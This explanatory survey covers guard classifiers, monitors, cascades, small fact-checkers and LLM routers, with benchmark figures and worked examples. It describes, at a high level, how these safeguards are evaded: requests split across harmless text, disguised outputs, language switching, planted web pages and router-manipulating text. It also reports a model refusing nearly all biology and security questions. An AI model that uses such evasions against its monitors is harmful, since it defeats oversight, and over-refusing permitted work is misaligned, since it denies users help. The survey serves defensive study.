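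Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic start from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for each item. They then translate and paraphrase these examples and add known jailbreak techniques to them. When the policy changes, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

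Openly published guards began in 2023 with Meta's Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to label both prompts and responses. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI published WildGuard, which also classifies whether a response is a refusal, and Google published ShieldGemma in several sizes. Meta's Prompt Guard, also from 2024, is far smaller and screens for jailbreaks and prompt injections rather than harmful topics.

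Qwen3Guard comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and covers 119 languages and dialects. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a third label, "controversial", for text that one service might allow and another might not. To find such text, the Qwen Team trained two versions of the guard on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one flagged text more readily. The team then applied the new label to examples on which the two versions disagreed. Operators can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

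The Qwen Team compares guards by F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags). Across seven English tests of prompts, the team reports an average of 90.0 for the 8B version of its guard, 85.8 for WildGuard and 79.4 for Llama Guard 3. The 90.0 uses whichever of the guard's two modes scored better on each test. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, roughly level with WildGuard and slightly below the 87.0 of another guard, PolyGuard.

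The mode makes a large difference to the score because the tests differ in how strictly they define unsafe content. On the Aegis test, the 8B version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation test, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. An operator therefore has to test a guard against the service's own policy, since a high average may come from tests that follow a different policy.

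OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons from a written policy that the developer supplies, rather than one built into the guard (*gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, 2025). The model reads the policy each time it classifies something, so a developer can change the rules without retraining it (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The two versions have about 20 and 120 billion parameters, which is large for a guard. On OpenAI's internal test with several policies, the larger version scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2% (Maginative, *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*). OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks.

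Newer designs develop both the reasoning and the streaming approaches. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) introduces a family of reasoning guards with as few as 0.6 billion parameters. *PGuard* (2026) presents a streaming guard for models that handle more than text, and builds it on the guarded model instead of running a separate one.

### How a second stage reduces false alarms

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. Its guard catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, 10,940 in all, and only 8.7% of its flags are right. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the guard catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

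$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

Benchmarks can hide this problem because harmful items make up a much larger share of them. On a test where half the items are harmful, the same guard would have 99% precision.

Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more harmful requests through. Another option is to send the 10,940 flagged requests to a better guard. If that guard confirms 98% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, the system stops 931 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so 65% of the final flags are correct. The system still catches 93% of the harmful requests, and the better guard processes only about 1% of the traffic.

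This calculation assumes that the two guards err independently. But the harmless requests that the first guard flags are likely to be unusual, such as a toxicologist's question about a lethal dose, and the second guard may flag them too. If the second guard confirmed 30% of the false flags instead of 5%, about 3,000 harmless requests would remain and precision would be only 24%. The second guard also can't recover the 50 harmful requests that the first one missed, so the operator has to set the first threshold low and accept many false flags at that stage.

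### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's first published system, from January 2025, used a single stage in which one classifier read every input and another read every output as the model generated it. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The ten test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

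That prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. The researchers then trained a more practical version and tested it automatically. The system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system cost 23.7% more. The human testing was done on the prototype, so it doesn't show how well the practical version would resist determined people.

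Later testing showed that attackers could get around this design by spreading a harmful request across harmless material, or by having the large model disguise its answer, so that neither the input nor the output looked harmful by itself. These attacks also made the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured two of them on Claude Opus 4. Its accuracy on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggested that an attacker could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

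An exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question, replaced the two classifiers. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. To reduce this, a first stage that needs about a third as much compute reads all the traffic and passes about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. Together, the two stages use roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the exchange classifier on everything, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that.

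The complete two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A newer second-stage model and more efficient software account for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the two-stage arrangement.

In the next version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first-stage model with a linear probe. As a language model processes a token, it computes many internal numbers, called activations. The probe takes a weighted sum of them and converts it into a probability of harm. Since the large model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters. Only someone who runs the large model can use a probe, because it requires access to the activations.

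The probe has to score every token, but each training label applied to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange often has a harmless opening, and ordinary training would teach the probe to score such openings as harmful. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave the most weight to the passages with the highest harm scores, so harmless openings had little effect on training. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifier did.

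In the final system the probe reads everything, and when its score is high enough, the Haiku-based classifier reads the exchange too. The decision then depends on a weighted sum of both logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2, which suggests an attack, and the classifier gives −4, which suggests there is none, the weighted sum is −0.7, so the classifier's score outweighs the probe's. Combining the two worked better than combining two separate classifiers. On the attacks, the Haiku-based classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with another separate classifier's, so the probe and the Haiku-based classifier were less likely to miss the same attacks. This only partly supports the assumption of independence, because their errors were still correlated. For these comparisons, the researchers chose the best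 weights using the same attacks they tested on, although equal weights did nearly as well.

The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, where "detailed" means at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
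|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small model first | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and convincing. Cunningham and colleagues overstate the improvement in the refusal rate when they compare 0.05% with the first paper's 0.38%, because they measured 0.073% for the older design themselves. The 0.05% comes from a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe flagged about 5.5% of that traffic for further checking, and the system then cleared more than 99% of what was flagged. The 0.05% includes correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. If one request in 10,000 was harmful and the system caught them all, four out of five refusals would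 still have been mistakes.

The evidence on security is weaker because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were no better than the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would be expected to turn up about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and would turn up one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. But the paid testers also found none in the version with the small model first, and experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

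### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for biological weapons, but its first stage, a fast classifier, decides only whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides whether the content is dangerous. The system checks the user's messages, the calls to external tools and the final answer. Recognising a topic is probably easier than recognising bad intent, but this design sends a lot of ordinary biology to the reasoning model.

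In OpenAI's tests, the topic classifier caught 96% of the biology conversations, and 74% of its flags were right. The reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and 65% of its flags were right. Multiplying the two recall figures would give a misleading estimate of the whole system's recall, because OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately hard cases, including some that an earlier version had missed. OpenAI says it accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous content.

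Outside testers found the monitor harder to get past than the model's own training. On a public testing platform run by the company Gray Swan, people made 28,367 attempts to jailbreak the model and submitted 277 jailbreaks. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two weren't harmful. FAR.AI, a safety research group, spent 80 hours testing and found one possible way past all the layers of protection, but it greatly reduced the quality of the answers.

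The UK AI Security Institute had access to prototypes of the safeguards and to the monitor models' reasoning, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't have. It found several jailbreaks that the monitor caught and one that evaded every layer, which OpenAI was fixing when it published the card. OpenAI says that developing such an attack in practice would have produced many flags and eventually a ban. The monitor can therefore be useful even when it misses the final attempt, if someone acts on the earlier flags.

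### How far a guard's confidence can be trusted

A two-stage system depends on accurate scores from the first guard, because a harmful request that it scores as almost certainly safe never reaches the second. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks and found them generally overconfident, with much worse calibration under jailbreak attacks. The guards were also less reliable on outputs from some large models than from others, so an operator who replaces the large model should retest the guard.

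The same study found that temperature scaling brings a guard's confidence closer to its actual accuracy. The operator divides the guard's logits by a number fitted on labelled examples. For example, a gap of 4 between the two logits gives 98% confidence, and dividing the logits by 2 lowers this to 88%. The scores stay in the same order, so at a given false positive rate the guard catches the same requests as before. Where no labelled examples are available, the study recommends contextual calibration, which corrects a guard's overall bias towards one label.

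Guards can also be less accurate on text unlike their training data. Changing the language is a convenient way to test this, because the topic can stay the same while the wording becomes unfamiliar. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a competing product, reports F1 scores for guards on responses in several languages. WildGuard scored 74.5 in English and 44.4 in Arabic, and Llama Guard 4 fell from 66.4 to 46.8. The 8B Qwen3Guard, which was trained on many languages, scored 78.4 and 77.2 in strict mode. The loss therefore seems to come from gaps in the training data, not from the small size of guards in general. An attacker can look for such gaps, and switching languages is one of the easiest ways to do so.

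The ranking of the guards depends on the test. In the English part of the OpenGuardrails comparison, WildGuard scores 74.5 and the 9B ShieldGemma scores 51.3. In *YuFeng-XGuard*'s English results for another test, ShieldGemma scores 90.3 and WildGuard scores 82.2. Both comparisons come from developers of rival guards.

### What happens to a flagged request

Systems used to refuse flagged requests, but in 2026 they often send them to another model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, its classifiers sent suspicious requests about hacking to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, developers could see in the logs which model had replied. This routing is the opposite of a cascade, which sends difficult queries to the stronger model.

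Anthropic uses the same approach for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that, in the apps, Opus 5 takes over flagged requests about biology and Opus 4.8 those about offensive hacking. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can turn off switching, and flagged conversations then pause instead. Anthropic also switches models automatically for flagged requests on Opus 5 and 5.5.

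Programs that call Fable 5 directly don't get a replacement answer unless their developers set one up. For a refused request, Anthropic returns the usual success code, with a field that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. A program that checks only the code could treat the refusal as an answer.

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 holds back the answer to some flagged requests while an additional automated check runs, then shows the user either the answer or a message that the content can't be shown. The user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster, less capable model, but the system doesn't switch models without telling the user. If an account sends many risky requests in a short time, OpenAI can temporarily check every request from it, including harmless ones. For its specialised cyber models, OpenAI may also limit access while it reviews the activity.

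A false alarm does less harm when the user still gets help from a replacement answer, so a developer can set a much lower threshold. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately flagged many requests that were probably harmless, leaving a wider "safety margin" than in any earlier release. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic retrained the classifier. It says the new one blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both versions, and Anthropic reports that the center's researchers considered the safeguards extremely strong.

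The wide margin led to many refusals. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. The model also refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with help from outside experts and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful content but gives no figure for what it misses, so the size of any loss in security is unclear.

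The classifiers also read web pages, files and other material that the user didn't write, which Anthropic warns can trigger a block. An attacker could plant suspicious text in a web page so that anyone who asks the strong model about the page gets the weaker one. In biology and some other categories, Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before any answer appears, which gives attackers a financial reason not to probe the guard. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. Honest users also pay for false alarms in these categories, although Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest there.

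## Small models that check a large model's claims and reasoning

A checker looks for false answers, which a guard model may let through. Small checkers can compare text with a source about as well as the best large models of early 2024 could. They have more trouble judging reasoning without a source, especially when the answer comes from a strong model. A strong model's mistakes are hard to spot, and the checker may make the same ones.

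### Comparing a claim with a document

Suppose a large model summarises an interview about flight delays. It writes that some airlines consider weather and labour disputes beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. The model's sentence makes four claims, two about the airlines and two about the experts, and one of the four is wrong. To find the error, a checker has to check every claim and combine remarks from different parts of the interview.

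The example comes from *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced small checkers for this task. Large models could already do it, but they were expensive. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate facts, so comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

MiniCheck treats each sentence of an answer as one claim and compares it with each document in turn. For document *D* and claim *c*, the model computes a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as support. The claim passes if at least one document supports it, so only the highest score matters:

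$$\text{score}(c) = \max_j M(D_j, c)$$

This rule assumes that a single document contains all the evidence for a claim, so a true sentence that combines a date from one report with a place from another can fail. The rule also gives a false claim several chances to pass. If the checker wrongly finds support in 5% of documents that contain none, and its errors are independent, a false claim compared with five documents passes 23% of the time.

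An attacker can get a false claim past the checker with a single web page written to support it, because the checker establishes only whether a source supports a claim.

### How MiniCheck learned to notice a missing fact

Developers need many examples of subtle errors to train such a checker. People had labelled some real errors, but mostly for testing. MiniCheck therefore used GPT-4 to generate training examples in two ways.

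One method starts with a claim written by a person. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only when combined. If the fact is that a new manager is older than her predecessor, one sentence might give her age as 52 and the other his as 47. GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all these sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim. To get one that doesn't, GPT-4 leaves out one sentence, such as the predecessor's age, and writes the document again. The new document covers the same subject but no longer shows who is older. GPT-4 also checks that the remaining sentence and the other facts don't establish the missing fact.

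The other method starts with a document written by a person, so that the training text resembles the text the checker will be used on. The developers split the document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. They then delete sentences from a part one at a time, and after each deletion GPT-4 judges which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. They also pair each summary with the other two parts, which may support some of the same facts in different words.

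As a result, the same claim appears both with documents that support it and with very similar documents that don't, so the model can't succeed just by matching topics. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. The developers added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing collection of difficult questions about whether one text follows from another, and fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter Flan-T5 model on the combined data. Because GPT-4 judged much of the synthetic data, MiniCheck may have learned some of GPT-4's mistakes.

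### Accuracy, cost and wrong labels

*MiniCheck* also combined ten datasets into a test called LLM-AggreFact, which contains about 13,000 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. Checkers are scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject, so a checker that accepts everything scores 50%.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the whole test |
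|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770M | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| AlignScore, 355M (an earlier small checker) | 70.4 | $0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6 | $4.75 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1 | $165 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | $107 |

MiniCheck came within 0.6 points of GPT-4 at less than 1/400 of the cost. The costs aren't quite comparable, because the developers used GPU rental prices for the small models and providers' prices for the large ones.

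An average of 75 is also not very high, and scores varied widely between datasets. MiniCheck scored 86.2 on REVEAL but only 59.0 on ExpertQA, which uses questions written by experts. GPT-4 scored 59.2 on ExpertQA, so both models did little better than guessing there.

Many fact-checking systems split each sentence into single facts and check each one. On this test, splitting raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, while requiring two to four times as many checks. Splitting can still help a person find an error, because MiniCheck returns a score without an explanation. The developers also tried rewriting sentences to make sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name. This didn't improve the scores either, but they expect it to matter when a system has to search for its own documents. They trained MiniCheck only on English data.

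Labeling errors in the tests make small differences between checkers hard to interpret. For *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), researchers used language models to find suspicious labels in fact-checking tests, examined them by hand, corrected the wrong ones, and moved ambiguous examples into a separate set. Their sample from AggreFact-CNN, one of the ten datasets in MiniCheck's test, had 47 examples under each of its two labels before these changes, and 62 and 21 after. MiniCheck had beaten GPT-4 on that dataset by 69.9 to 66.7, a gap that errors on this scale could easily create or hide. The overall gap of 0.6 points is therefore no reason to prefer GPT-4, but the difference in cost is far too large for wrong labels to explain.

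### Judging reasoning without a source

When a user asks for a calculation or a logical argument, the checker may have no document to compare the answer with, only the problem and the proposed solution. Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. For example, confirming that 97 × 89 = 8,633 is faster than factoring 8,633. But many problems have no such shortcut, and a checker that can't solve the problem may not recognise a correct solution.

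*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters. GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters each solved problems and checked the solutions of all 15 models. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 in reasoning about texts. Each checker wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict, without seeing the correct answer. The study measured the share of right answers each checker accepted and its catch rate, the share of wrong answers it rejected.

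On harder problems, the checkers rejected more correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught did not change consistently. The checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. Their own solutions were more often wrong on hard problems, which sometimes led them to reject correct answers. In the hard group, the checker's own solution contained an error in 39.1% of the mistaken rejections.

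By contrast, the strength of the model that wrote the answer only slightly affected how often verifiers accepted right answers, but it greatly affected how often they caught wrong ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other errors that are easy to see. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently, so every later step looks right.

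A more capable checker helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where checking accuracy rose steadily with solving accuracy. Balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% on hard mathematics problems, and the checkers did worse than guessing on hard problems about texts.

Wrong answer keys may explain part of that last result. If a question's key is wrong, models that solve the question correctly get no credit, so the question looks hard. A checker that accepts the correct solution is also marked wrong. One of the three sources of the questions was FOLIO, a collection of logic puzzles. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports that FOLIO has so many wrong or ambiguous labels that they compromise the evaluation of models.

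These results favour using a strong checker with a weak generator, which is the reverse of having a small model check a large one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points. Among only the answers that GPT-4o accepted, the gap was 2.5 points. For strong generators, Qwen2.5-7B was almost as useful a checker as GPT-4o, but only because neither helped much, with a gain of at most about 10 points.

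Choosing a checker from a different model family may help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares models checking their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models in other families. The study treats the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 as separate families, so some of its cross-family pairs share much of their training. Zhou and colleagues cite concurrent work by Lu and others that found checking across families particularly effective.

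### Combining many weak checkers

If no single checker is reliable, a system can combine several. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 checkers with 7 to 72 billion parameters scored them. Some checkers were reward models, which are trained to score answers, and others were ordinary language models instructed to act as judges. The table shows how often different methods of choosing an answer selected a correct one, averaged over four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

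| Way of choosing among the answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Average the scores of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect checker | 91.9% |

An unweighted average of the reward models' scores did worse than ignoring the checkers and taking the most common answer. The checkers differed widely in accuracy, so the less accurate ones needed less weight. Developers normally learn such weights from thousands of labelled answers. Weaver instead estimates each checker's accuracy mainly from how often the checkers agree with each other, and uses labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how often answers are correct.

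A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three checkers have accuracies *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, which are the same for right and wrong answers, and suppose their errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$A_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)$$

With three checkers, the agreement rates of the three pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If the pairs agree 74%, 58% and 56% of the time, and each checker is better than chance, the only solution is 90%, 80% and 60%. The system can then weight the checkers' votes according to their accuracies. Suppose an answer is as likely to be right as wrong before any votes. If the 90% checker accepts it and the other two reject it, the answer has a 60% chance of being right, although a majority vote would reject it.

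The method's estimates can be badly wrong if checkers make the same mistakes. If the 80% and 60% checkers share some errors, so that they agree 66% of the time instead of 56%, the same equations give accuracies of about 74%, 99% and 66%. The best checker then gets less weight because the two worse ones agree more often. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also assume independence in their model, but they found that each additional checker helped less than the last because the checkers had correlated biases on hard examples.

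Running more than 30 checkers on every answer takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained one model with about 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's performance on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They report that it cut computation by 99.97%, but their figures of 35.35 exaFLOPs per question for Weaver and 1.01 for the small model imply about 97% (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). These figures may include the computation used to write the 100 answers. The researchers trained the small model on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%, so its performance on other kinds of questions is uncertain.

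Weaver's results also concern a different task from deciding whether to trust a single answer. Weaver picks the best of 100 answers, and it picks one even when all 100 are wrong, as they were for about 8% of the questions. An operator who wants to withhold bad answers would also need a threshold for rejecting them.

### When a small model and a large model agree

*CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines checking against a source with a second attempt at the answer. The large model, GPT-3.5 or Google's text-unicorn, reads five documents, answers the question and cites the documents it relied on. The small model, Tulu 2 with 13 billion parameters, then answers the same question using only the cited documents. If the two answers are similar enough, the system accepts the large model's answer.

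If the small and large models disagree, the system keeps the statements they agree on, adds new documents and has the large model try again. After at most four rounds, it outputs the large model's last answer, whether or not the small model agrees. Only the small model does the checking in the original design, but the survey by Wang and colleagues describes two models that answer in parallel until they reach consensus.

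A small model's lack of knowledge can help it check citations. A large model may remember an answer from its training and cite a document that doesn't contain it. A small model is less likely to know the answer, so it tends to fail when the citation is bad. Hsu and colleagues tested this on QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists, such as the films for which a director also wrote the music. With text-unicorn, the average score for correctness and citations rose from 24.6 without checking to 27.5 with a 13B checker, but only to 26.4 with a 70B checker from the same family. The 13B checker's score fell to 25.6 when that checker could read all the documents instead of only the cited ones.

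The small and large models can agree on a wrong answer. If a cited document is false, both can repeat its error, and an attacker who plants a document may get both to accept it. The models may also have learned the same error in training. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that both models can invent the same facts, and that answers that pass the check still contain errors. Even with checking, only about 30% of the items in text-unicorn's lists matched the reference answers exactly.

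CaLM's similarity test is another weak point. It measures how many two-word sequences the answers share, and on one dataset it required a score of 0.5. The sentences "The dose is 5 mg per day for adults" and "The dose is 50 mg per day for adults" share six of their eight two-word sequences, for a score of 0.75. The system would treat them as agreeing despite the tenfold difference in dose.

### How many errors a checker leaves

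Suppose a large model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A checker catches 80% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of the right ones. Of the answers that pass, 20 are wrong and 855 are right, so the remaining error rate is 20 / 875, or 2.3%. If *e* is the error rate before checking, *r* the catch rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

$$\text{remaining error rate} = \frac{e(1-r)}{e(1-r) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

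If the checker shares many of the large model's mistakes and its catch rate therefore falls to 40%, then 60 wrong answers pass along with the same 855 right ones. The error rate among passing answers is then 6.6%, and the operator gets nearly three times as many errors as expected. At the 17% catch rate that Zhou and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-72B on Qwen3-32B's answers, the error rate would be 8.8%, barely below the original 10%.

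The operator also has to decide what to do with the flagged answers. With an 80% catch rate, the checker flags 125 answers, 45 of which are correct. If the system withholds them all, users lose 45 correct answers to avoid 80 wrong ones. Sending them to a person or a stronger model can recover the correct ones, but it costs more.

As with guards, a catch rate measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Replacing the large model with a better one reduces the number of errors, but those that remain may be harder to catch. Suppose errors fall from 100 to 50 per 1,000 answers, but the catch rate drops from 80% to 40%. The number of wrong answers that reach users then rises from 20 to 30.

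### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. It used published results for 71 models on Helm, a set of evaluations from Stanford, and for 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%.

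Some of this overlap is expected, since writers of multiple-choice questions often include a tempting wrong option, but it still makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and another 70%, with independent errors, so both are wrong on 6% of questions. If each picks at random among three wrong options on those questions, 3.4% of the answers on which the models agree will be wrong. If they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time, 6% of the agreed answers will be wrong. That share would be higher if the models also tended to fail on the same questions.

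Models from the same developer shared more mistakes, as did models with the same underlying design or a similar size. On Hugging Face, having the same developer raised the rate of agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same design raised it by 7.6. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often, while having the same developer added only 2.2 points.

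The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that their errors are independent. Google's text-unicorn, one of the large models in the CaLM experiments, and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related.

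Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes the models' probabilities into account. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement that independent models with the same accuracy would show:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

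Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on questions with four options. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If the two models agree on 75% of the questions, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / 0.347, or about 0.28. A CAPA of zero means the models agree only as often as independent models would.

The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more similar among the more capable models. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding on accuracy, although the studies partly overlap because both use results from the Hugging Face leaderboard.

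Goel and colleagues also tested whether similarity between models affects judging. Nine models judged free-form answers from other models without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. The link tended to be stronger for small judges than for large ones. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower than the Llama model on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%).

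Using a small checker from a different developer should reduce shared mistakes, because the two models then differ in size, family and accuracy. But a less accurate model also tends to be worse at checking, so it may miss the large model's subtle errors even if its own mistakes are different. Neither study measured how a checker's catch rate changes as its mistakes become more like the generator's, so their figures can't show whether shared mistakes would cut that rate from, say, 80% to 40% or by much less.

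Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates against known answers for each pair of model and judge. The large model in the earlier example has an error rate of 10%, so someone would have to label about 1,000 of its answers to find 100 wrong ones. If the checker caught 80 of those, its true catch rate would probably be between about 72% and 88%, and the remaining error rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 3.2%.

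## A router that chooses between a small and a large model

A router has to predict from the question alone whether the small model will answer well enough, whereas a checker can read the finished answer. Researchers have found that an attacker can make many routers choose the large model for almost any question by adding a short piece of text. Even without an attacker, routers often respond more to a question's topic than to its difficulty.

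### How a router decides

A typical router computes a score *S*(*x*) for each query *x*, which estimates how much the query needs the stronger model. It then compares the score with a threshold τ:

$$\text{model}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{strong} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{weak} & \text{if } S(x) < \tau \end{cases}$$

Much of the security research uses four routers from RouteLLM, an open-source project from 2024. Its developers trained them largely on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question. The first router looks up similar past queries and checks which model won. The second, based on matrix factorization, represents queries and models as lists of numbers and computes how well they match. The third is BERT, a small text classifier, and the fourth is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned to rate how hard a query is.

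The threshold τ controls the cost, and the owner can set it from a sample of ordinary traffic, as with a guard model. To send 20% of queries to the strong model, the owner scores 1,000 typical queries and sets τ so that only the 200 with the highest scores go to that model.

A threshold chosen using sample queries works only while real queries resemble the sample. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) wanted to send half of all queries to the strong model. A threshold based on Chatbot Arena conversations sent it about 98% of school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so they had to set a separate threshold for each test. A company whose customers start asking a different kind of question could get a much larger bill even without an attack.

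### A limit on the expensive model's share

Shafran and colleagues use the term "control plane" for the part of a system that decides which models to run. Control plane integrity means that adversarial queries can't subvert those decisions. To test for it, the owner needs a policy that states how the system should use its models. For a router, the policy can be that at most a fraction ε of *n* queries reach the strong model:

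$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j \le \varepsilon$$

Here *s*ⱼ is 1 if query *j* goes to the strong model and 0 if it goes to the weak one. An attacker succeeds by pushing the average above ε. The policy applies to the traffic as a whole, so the owner can't detect a violation from a single query.

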